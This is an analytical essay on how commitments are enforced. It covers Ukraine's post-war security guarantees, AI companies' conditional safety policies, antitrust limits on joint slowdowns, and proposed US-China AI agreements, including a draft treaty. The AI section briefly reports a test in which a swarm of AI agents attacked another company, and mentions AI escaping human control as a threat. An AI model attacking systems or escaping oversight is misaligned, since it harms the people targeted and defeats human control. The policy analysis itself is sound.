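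Four days later, Zadorozhnyy (2026), in *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees*, reported that American negotiators had privately ruled out both troops and bases in post-war Ukraine. The third stage is still possible, because American aircraft and missiles could strike from outside the country, but it is less likely, because a Russian attack would not endanger American soldiers in Ukraine. The report again relies on unnamed sources, and one American official said that Washington wanted to settle the guarantees in the final peace deal.

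### Telling a probe from an accident

Both sides would break almost any ceasefire along a front this long, sometimes by accident. A drone may stray, a local commander may disobey orders, or a soldier may mistake a repair crew for attackers. Russia could also order small attacks to see how the guarantors respond, and the two kinds of incident might look the same from the other side of the line. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, meaning the parties see only uncertain signs of whether a partner has complied.

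Suppose Ukraine's partners put the chance that Russia is deliberately probing at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that incidents occur in 90% of weeks if Russia is probing and in 30% if it isn't. A week with an incident is three times as likely if Russia is probing, so under Bayes' rule each such week multiplies the odds by three.

| Incident weeks in a row | Odds of probing | Probability |
|---|---|---|
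| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |

After one week with many violations, it is still more likely than not that nobody in Moscow ordered them. A military response then would probably punish an accident and might restart the war. But if the guarantors wait until they are sure, Russia can probe for weeks without a response.

A graduated response avoids this problem by starting with mild steps and adding stronger ones as the evidence grows. Suppose a step brings a gain g if Russia is probing and does harm h if it is not. The step is worth taking once the probability of probing exceeds h/(g + h). If a warning has a gain of 3 and a harm of 1, it is worth issuing above 25%, which one incident week is enough to reach. If moving coalition troops forward adds a gain of 6 or a harm of 6, the threshold is 50%, which is passed after the second week. If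 a joint military response adds a gain of 10 or a harm of 40, the threshold is 80%, which takes three weeks to reach.

These figures assume that the weeks are independent, but in practice they would not be, because one exchange of fire often leads to another. If an accidental incident raised the chance of another the next week from 30% to 60%, three bad weeks in a row would put the probability of probing at only 63%, too low for the military response.

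A quiet week should also lower suspicion, because quiet weeks are seven times as likely without probing. After three bad weeks, one quiet week lowers the probability of probing from 87% to 49%. If the Russian government knew this, it would make sure some weeks were quiet, so monitors could not treat the 90% as fixed.

Turning the table into a rule that three incident weeks in a row always lead to force would be a mistake. Even if Russia never probed, there would be about a 64% chance of such a run at some point in a year. The partners would also have to count the quiet weeks before the run.

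The scale of an attack is better evidence than the number of incidents. If several brigades cross the line together, hardly anyone will think it was an accident. If such an attack is a hundred times as likely when Russia's government has ordered hostilities as when it hasn't, a single one raises the probability that it has from 20% to 96%. The reported plan makes sense here because it reserves American forces for an attack that widens, but it is less useful against small incidents that go on for months.

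### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Edward Green and Robert Porter studied how to punish cheating when the evidence is uncertain in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). In their model, cartel members choose in secret how much to produce and can see only the market price. A low price may mean that a member has cheated by producing too much, or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree that whenever the price falls below a set level, they will compete freely for a fixed number of periods and then return to their quotas.

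If the punishment is long enough, no firm cheats. Prices still sometimes fall below the trigger, and every firm can work out that weak demand was the cause. The firms must carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices.

The basic repeated game can illustrate how much both sides might lose to false alarms in a ceasefire. Each side gets 3 per period when both comply and 1 during a punishment. Suppose an incident sets off a punishment in 30% of the periods in which both comply, and probing raises this to 90%. With δ = 0.95, a punishment must last at least four periods to deter probing. Each side then averages 1.97, with later periods discounted, even though neither cheats. Permanent punishment would also deter probing, but the average would fall to 1.30 because the first false alarm would end the agreement. If better monitoring cut false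 alarms to 10%, two periods of punishment would be enough and the average would rise to 2.69. Good sensors and inspectors can therefore be worth more to both sides than a harsher threat.

This logic suits reversible measures, such as suspending part of the sanctions relief that Russia might get in a peace deal, but it suits air strikes poorly. A cartel can return to its quotas after a mistaken price war, but a guarantor that kills Russian soldiers in response to an accident may be unable to restore the ceasefire.

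Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested more forgiving rules in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). They ran a computer tournament with the 63 strategies from one of Axelrod's earlier contests and some new ones, and gave every move a 1% chance of coming out wrong. Tit for tat, which complies first and then copies the partner's last move, has trouble with these errors because a single mistaken defection makes two such players take turns retaliating. Each then averages 2.5 points per move instead of 3 until another mistake changes the pattern.

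A generous version of tit for tat leaves 10% of defections unpunished, which ends an exchange of retaliation after about ten rounds on average. Wu and Axelrod found it highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise. Against players that had, a contrite version did even better. It does not retaliate when its own mistake provoked the other player's defection.

Contrition would be hard to achieve along the front in Ukraine, because the side at fault must admit its mistake, at least to itself, and a government that denies every incident would not make amends for one. The Paris Declaration leaves room for contrition by providing for a commission to "determine remedies" after a breach. Russia might, for example, pull back the unit responsible and pay for the damage, and Ukraine would then not retaliate.

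Ukraine and its partners could let some isolated incidents pass with only a protest, even if the other side did not admit to them, as long as they kept counting them. But with the payoffs used here, a patient party to the agreement gains from occasional defections once more than a third of them go unanswered.

### Who would attribute an incident

The leaders in Paris agreed that a Special Commission would attribute responsibility for breaches and that the coalition would have a seat on it. They did not say publicly whether Russia would also have a seat, how the commission would vote or how long it could take. Russia could block any finding against itself if it were a member and the commission worked by consensus. If it were not a member, it would dismiss the findings as the work of Ukraine's allies. The Berlin statement still mentions American-led monitoring but not the commission.

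From 2014 to 2022, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) monitored the front line in eastern Ukraine, but their mandate did not allow them to say officially who was responsible for ceasefire violations. The mission had to close after Russia, an OSCE member, refused to extend its mandate in 2022. The observers counted more than 90,000 violations in 2021 alone, most of them single explosions or bursts of fire. At that rate, a plan that started a 72-hour count at every violation would run continuously.

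The reported deadlines are also very short. A commission could hardly take evidence and reach a finding within a day, so Ukraine would have to judge the first breach itself. Each guarantor would probably have to judge for itself by the third day, as the Locarno guarantors did in 1936. Washington would lead the monitoring and, having mediated the ceasefire, would have a reason to treat incidents as minor. The partners could leave less to dispute by agreeing beforehand that certain acts, such as armoured vehicles crossing the line or a missile hitting a city, count as violations without further inquiry.

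### Whether the guarantors would fight

Western governments have refused to fight Russia over Ukraine since 2022, when Russian troops were advancing on Kyiv. The response plan would require them to be more willing to fight over a broken ceasefire than they were over a full invasion. *Coalition of the Willing*, a 2025 study by Major and Ebert for the German Marshall Fund, found broad support for helping Ukraine but little willingness to send troops. Most of the governments studied had already assigned nearly all their forces to NATO's defence plans, and many wanted an American backstop before they would take part.

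The planned force is small. Early models ranged from 20,000 to 150,000 soldiers, and by January 2026 officials were discussing 15,000 to 30,000. In 2025 planners expected to station the troops in western Ukraine, far from the front. Major and Ebert ask whether air defences in Lviv could deter Russia from bombarding Kharkiv, about 900 kilometres to the east. They warn against a "bluff and pray" approach, in which a force without credible reinforcements tempts Russia to test it.

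Even a small force could act as a tripwire, like the one in Greenland, and give Paris and London much more at stake, but only if Russia attacked where their soldiers were. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine security guarantees are futile without increased pressure on Putin* notes that the Paris Declaration does not even settle whether the force's mandate would include self-defense.

The coalition has reduced some of the delay by setting up a headquarters in Paris, holding exercises and planning weapons depots that Ukraine could draw on if it were attacked. National procedures could still delay the response. Germany, for instance, normally needs a parliamentary vote before it sends armed forces into action abroad. Unless parliaments approve the second stage when the ceasefire begins, several members may still be debating it on the third day.

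### What Russia could do in 72 hours

The delay gives everyone time to find out whether an incident was an accident. Russia also learns from it how long it can fight before facing American forces. Ukraine's army would probably keep Russia from taking much territory in three days. The leaders who met in Berlin said Russia had not taken any strategically important town in 2026, though they have an interest in saying so. But missiles and drones can wreck a power station in one night.

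Russia could also use salami tactics, attacking for sixty hours, stopping, and attacking again later. If the next stage begins only if the fighting continues, the coalition's response might end when the first attack stops, and the next attack would start a new count. The partners could prevent this by carrying the count over, so that a second attack within, say, six months began at the stage the first had reached. The published accounts of the plan include no such rule. In the Bayesian example, earlier incidents similarly continue to affect the estimate until enough quiet weeks have passed.

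### Russia's objection to Western troops

The Kremlin has consistently rejected the multinational force. On 25 November 2026 its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called any deployment of foreign troops in Ukraine "absolutely unacceptable", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Deployment of Foreign Military in Ukraine Absolutely Unacceptable for Russia* (2026). Vladimir Putin had said a year earlier that Russia would regard such troops as legitimate targets. In July Peskov also said that nobody could formulate guarantees for Ukraine without Russia's participation, according to Sputnik's *Ukraine Security Framework Impossible Without Russian Participation* (2026). If Russia helped design a guarantee, it might gain a say in whether anyone responded to a Russian attack.

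Kushner claimed in Berlin that Moscow had got used to the idea of an Article 5-like guarantee, though he admitted it was still sceptical. Mediafax's *Oferta lui Zelenski pentru țările NATO* cites American sources who said Putin might drop his opposition if the talks went well. Both claims come from the side promoting the deal, and Russia's public statements do not support them. If Putin does accept a guarantee, it may be because the Americans have taken the troops out of it.

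Because the guarantees start only with a ceasefire, Russia can keep Western troops out by continuing to fight. The Atlantic Council's analyst expected this sequence to strengthen Moscow's objections, and according to *The consequences of the Paris Declaration* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM, the declaration brought a settlement no closer. Fearon's finding that strong enforcement makes an agreement harder to negotiate applies especially strongly here. Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" in October 2026, and within a day Ukraine reported strikes on a power plant and other energy sites (CBS News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy says it's "increasingly evident that Russia is unwilling to accept* (2026)). The response plan had no agreed truce to enforce, and in November the leaders in Berlin were still asking Russia to accept one for the winter.

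In late November Boris Johnson, the former British prime minister, proposed sending European troops before a ceasefire. Russia could then no longer keep them out by refusing to stop fighting. But the troops would have no ceasefire to uphold, and their governments would have to decide at once whether to fight if Russia fired on them.

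## Safety commitments among AI companies

AI companies have much less power to punish a rival that drops its safeguards than Ukraine's partner governments have to punish Russia, and antitrust law limits what the companies may do together against that rival. Their written policies therefore mostly concern their own conduct, and tend to release a company from its promises if a competitor is careless.

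### Clauses that depend on competitors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Early versions committed Anthropic to adequate safeguards regardless of what other developers did. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, those developers "would set the pace". The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

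Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has included an appendix on competitors since Version 3.0 (2026). In Version 3.4, in force since July, the appendix contains three conditional promises. OpenAI added a different kind of clause to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in an April 2025 revision.

| | Condition | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is in the lead** | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
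| **Anthropic's competitors are careful** | It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard** | It has strong evidence of a significant improvement that it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
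| **OpenAI's competitor is careless** | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own requirements if it says so publicly, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor |

Each company decides for itself whether its conditions are met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information it needs and will have to use its "best judgment". Outside reviewers examine its risk reports, and a separate yearly review checks whether it followed its main procedures, but neither process includes a ruling on what competitors are doing.

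OpenAI's clause resembles the escalator clauses in the naval treaties. It requires firm proof, which could be as hard to get as proof of the *Yamato*, because many safeguards operate inside a company. It also shares those clauses' weakness, since lowering safeguards at OpenAI exposes the public to a second risky system without hurting the careless competitor.

Anthropic's promise about careful competitors stops applying if even one competitor is careless. Suppose there are five relevant competitors, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument. The chance that all five can is only 33%. If Anthropic also has only a 70% chance of getting strong evidence about each careful competitor, the chance that the promise applies falls to about 6%. Better evidence would make the promise much more likely to apply, even if no company became safer.

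If a rival drops its safeguards, the harshest response Anthropic has promised is to stop holding itself back. This threat is credible because Anthropic would want to keep up anyway, but it deters only a company that prefers mutual caution to a race. Naval matching had the same problem. Anthropic remains free to pause in any circumstances, as it clarified in April (Anthropic, 2026), and it promises to "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover.

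The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating AI research has probably helped double the pace of AI progress. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That sounds close to the threshold, but Anthropic applies the test itself, and the test compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much.

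### Promises a company can rewrite

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the older policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Any plan has this problem if the party that must respond also decides whether the condition for responding has been met.

One of the people at Anthropic who pushed for the change wrote in *responsible scaling policy v3* that some readers would miss the feeling of "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both are right about the text, and their disagreement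 shows that a commitment does little to bind a company that can amend it.

Anthropic had already removed one promise by revising its policy. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would require the fourth level, though the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

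Anthropic's board must approve any change after consulting a trust that the company set up to oversee its mission. The company must publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect. It can therefore change its commitments without advance notice, much as a state could leave an arms-control treaty that had no notice period for withdrawal.

### Inspectors without penalties

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was concerned that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and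 democratic governments would seek cooperation with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and OpenAI followed. This step provides verification, and every later step depends on it. METR's estimate in November drew on internal data and staff interviews, so outsiders are learning things they previously could not. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, judges that neither company has given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because each has trade secrets to protect. If an evaluator reported a broken promise, the company's reputation would suffer, and customers, employees or politicians might react, but rival companies have not agreed on how they would respond.

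The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump later that month, is also voluntary. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic and announced dates (CNA, 2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
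| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place; "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The announcement mentions no penalty for missing a date. A company that ignored its auditor would have to explain itself to a committee of its own board, and perhaps to the White House. But a missed deadline, such as having no auditor in place on 31 December, would be easy to see, unlike a failure to keep most of the other promises.

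### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safeguards and human capabilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can reliably monitor what a model does. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that common standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind.

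OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the N pieces of text that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Perplexities are not directly comparable between models that divide text into different pieces. Suppose one model splits a word in two and gives each half a probability of 0.5, while another keeps the word whole and gives it 0.25. They predict the word equally well, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second has a perplexity of 4. An agreement would need a correction for this, a common test text, and some assurance that nobody had trained on that text.

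Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had suggested the perplexity measure a week earlier, conceded that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit and still build a much more capable system. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures. It also notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to verify compliance, or specify what happens if a company breaks the rules. Without those terms, a rival can agree to the proposal without giving anything up.

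### Pausing alone

Anthropic has also slowed down without waiting for other companies. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model. The company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment with human intentions. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it has also postponed the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable.

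The six-week delay is a large sacrifice if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, because it would use up almost half of a three-month lead. OpenAI made a similar sacrifice in September, when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company says it did this at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals kept comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

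Neither pause punishes competitors, because neither depends on what they do. A rival that knows a company will hold back regardless has good reason to carry on. Google, for instance, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker.

A unilateral pause can still make a later agreement easier. It is a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, and a company that meant to cheat on a joint slowdown would be less likely to accept it. The strength of this signal depends on how much the company gave up. Smaller-scale research continues, and Amodei expects it to recover some, but far from all, of the lost time, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Some of the security work was probably necessary anyway. Anthropic's shares, which had been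 trading for eleven days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the harder criticism that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The critic still believes the company delayed something, because its share prospectus, filed in October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Securities law may thus be the strongest sanction behind any of these promises, but it lets a company change its mind as long as it doesn't lie to investors.

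### Why rivals cannot easily punish together

Anthropic's competitors could hurt a defector most by acting together. They might refuse to sell it computing power, stop licensing their models to it, or agree to release competing products at once. American antitrust law forbids many agreements of this kind, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. This legal risk raises c, the responder's own loss from responding, in the earlier calculation.

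Four paying users of AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, and that subscribers will get less for their money. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

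The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The plaintiffs will have to show that a few public messages of support amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult. A detailed pact with triggers and penalties would be much easier to prove.

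Two Supreme Court cases show that good intentions may not protect an agreement among competitors. In 1978 the court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1941 it ruled against the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members refused to supply shops that sold copies of their dresses. The guild used investigators, hearings and fines, which solved many of the enforcement problems described in earlier sections. The court objected to this system because a private group had taken on the work of a government.

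AI companies that agreed to slow down together would need to police one another, much as the cartel members in Green and Porter's model do, and antitrust law exists largely to make such arrangements fail.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. The argument for a waiver is that companies will otherwise avoid even harmless cooperation for fear of being sued. The argument against it is that industries have often used safety as an excuse to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

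The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One, quoted anonymously in the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), worried that if courts could weigh safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh other social goals too. Another thought a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law.

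Guidance would probably be enough for sharing test results or agreeing on how to measure perplexity, but it would help less with a joint punishment. The Justice Department can state in a letter whether it currently intends to sue, but only Congress could stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing. Even with a full exemption, each company would still hope that another would take on the burden of confronting the defector.

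The lawful responses that remain are mostly ones a company can take alone, such as publishing evidence against a rival, refusing its business or hiring away its staff. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Losing recruits is a real sanction in an industry short of researchers, but he is describing his own company's success, and a firm set on racing could offer higher pay.

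### Making the law the enforcer

A law could punish the defector without releasing everyone else from their commitments. In the basic game, a company gets 5 from defecting and 3 from complying, so an immediate, guaranteed penalty of 2 cancels the gain, no matter how impatient the company is. If regulators catch only half of all violations, the penalty must be 4. But a fine may not deter a company that expects a decisive lead. Amodei therefore wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of an unsafe model, which would stop a defector before it gains anything.

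He also wants mandatory testing by agencies or evaluators they license, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successor. Under a common rule, companies would not have to judge whether all their rivals were careful, and a pause would hurt each one less because the others would have to pause too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, before any international agreement.

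A law's effect would depend on what it required. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. A power to stop training is harder to evade than a legal duty to write reports. Mowshowitz doubts that such a duty would bind an unwilling company, since a report can technically comply while revealing little.

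The main political objection is that large companies would benefit from the rules they are asking for. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators, and said the state laws it encouraged were hurting startups. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, made a similar complaint about the November essay. He argued that regulating companies with large legal teams lets those companies write the rules, and that Amodei had not said who would control the officials with the power to switch AI off.

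Legislators have tried to spare small firms by applying some measures only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, but Lawfare reports that startups dispute that this spares them. A threshold addresses complaints about paperwork better than complaints about large developers' influence, because officials would still depend on the largest developers for much of their technical knowledge. The alternative of an antitrust exemption would make the problem of influence worse by letting the incumbents decide among themselves who had defected, with no court or legislature to correct them.

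An American law would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei thinks American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies produced two new generations a year and made no progress during the required waits, a wait of 60 to 90 days for each generation would use up four to six months of that lead every year. The actual loss would be smaller because other research could continue during the wait, but a six-month lead would still not last many years.

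## Proposed AI agreements between states

American developers could spend more time on safety without losing their lead if Chinese developers slowed down too. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They had not agreed to limit AI development, so there were no limits yet for a defection plan to enforce. Researchers have already drafted such plans, and the most detailed one would allow a state to destroy another state's data centres.

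### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks ended with the change of American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

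In September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the US government calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

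| | Form | If a party ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Human control over nuclear use (2024)** | Affirmed by both presidents | No stated consequence |
| **AI dialogue** | Announced by both governments | No stated consequence |
| **Incident channel** | Announced by both governments | No stated consequence |
| **Human involvement in military decisions** | Bessent's spoken account | No stated consequence |

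The last item comes from Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi only as wanting to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Nobody has defined a major military action, and it is hard to see how one side could check whether an officer on the other side had approved an attack or merely watched a machine launch it.

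The incident channel is also unfinished. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that China promised greater cooperation on AI at the meeting, but that there was no major breakthrough.

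### When cheating would pay

A state that violated a limit on AI development could gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage big enough to defeat or ignore any response, and so escape punishment. Most of the earlier cases did not involve this danger. The formulas in the first section assume that the injured side can still respond after it detects a violation.

Let p be the chance that a cheat gains such a lead before the response bites. Let W be the value of winning in this way, D the value to the cheat if the response comes in time, and C the value of continued cooperation. W is larger than D. Cheating is then worth pW + (1 − p)D, and it does not pay if this is no more than C. Rearranging gives

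p ≤ (C − D)/(W − D).

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody can measure these values. If C = 60, D = 20 and W = 100, a state gains nothing by cheating as long as p is at most 40/80, or 0.5.

The speed of detection and response affects this condition through p. Suppose a cheat needs between 6 and 30 months to gain a decisive lead, with every length equally likely. If detection and response together take 18 months, p is 0.5, right at the limit. If they take 12 months, p is 0.25, well below the limit. Making the punishment harsher helps less. Even if the response left the cheat with nothing, so that D = 0, the limit would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

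The value of W so far depends on the winner controlling what it builds. If the cheating state's government sees a 30% risk that the project ends in a catastrophe, which it values at zero, W falls to 70 and the limit rises to 40/50, or 0.8. The table gives the limit for other estimates of the risk. In its last column, a race replaces the punishment. The other side resumes development, and the cheating state has an even chance of finishing first, with the same risk of catastrophe. Its government also values finishing second at zero.

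| Risk of catastrophe | Highest safe p with a punishment (D = 20) | Highest safe p with a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A government that put the risk at 40% would never gain by cheating, whatever the other side did, so it would stay in the agreement without a threat. A government that sees no risk is very hard to deter from cheating by threatening to race, because it would still have an even chance of winning the race.

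The two sides may well disagree about the risk. Suppose p is 0.6, and one government puts the risk at 30% and the other at 5%. Then p is below the first government's limit of 0.8 but above the second's limit of 0.53, so the second cheats. The response therefore has to deter the less worried side and, to be safe, any government that might next take power on either side.

How bad a catastrophe would be matters as much as how likely it is. Giving extinction a value of 0 puts it only 20 points below being caught. If a government instead valued it at −500, a 10% risk would reduce W to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40, which is less than it gets from cooperating. People who think a 10% risk should decide the choice are in effect using a number like −500. Trump presumably isn't, since he called the technology "almost completely good" in Shenzhen.

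Suspicion has the opposite effect. If a government thinks there is a 25% chance that its partner is already cheating and will win, complying is worth 0.75 × 60, or 45, and the original limit of 0.5 drops to 0.31. Good monitoring therefore both lowers p and makes compliance feel safer.

### The draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks AI built with current methods is likely to escape human control. They admit that no government has the political will to sign the agreement yet.

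The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, which is less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

The draft agreement also bans research that would make training more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would need permission to do it. The ban is probably the least popular part of the draft, but without it the limit on training would gradually lose its effect even if every party obeyed it.

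An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues. Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating sends it a notice. The other party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for the explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can take up the complaint. If it finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force.

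The weak point is the inspection of suspected sites. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's call, but the council can make that call only by consensus, so while it has two members, either can block an inspection of itself. Refusal would look bad, as Japan's silence about the *Yamato* did, but Article X does not treat it as proof of a violation. The draft relies instead on American and Chinese intelligence, and gives both countries everything the agreement's technical body learns.

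### Force without a vote

Article XII of the draft allows a party to take Protective Actions when it has "credible evidence" that anyone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These include hacking a project to sabotage it, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. A party should first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time.

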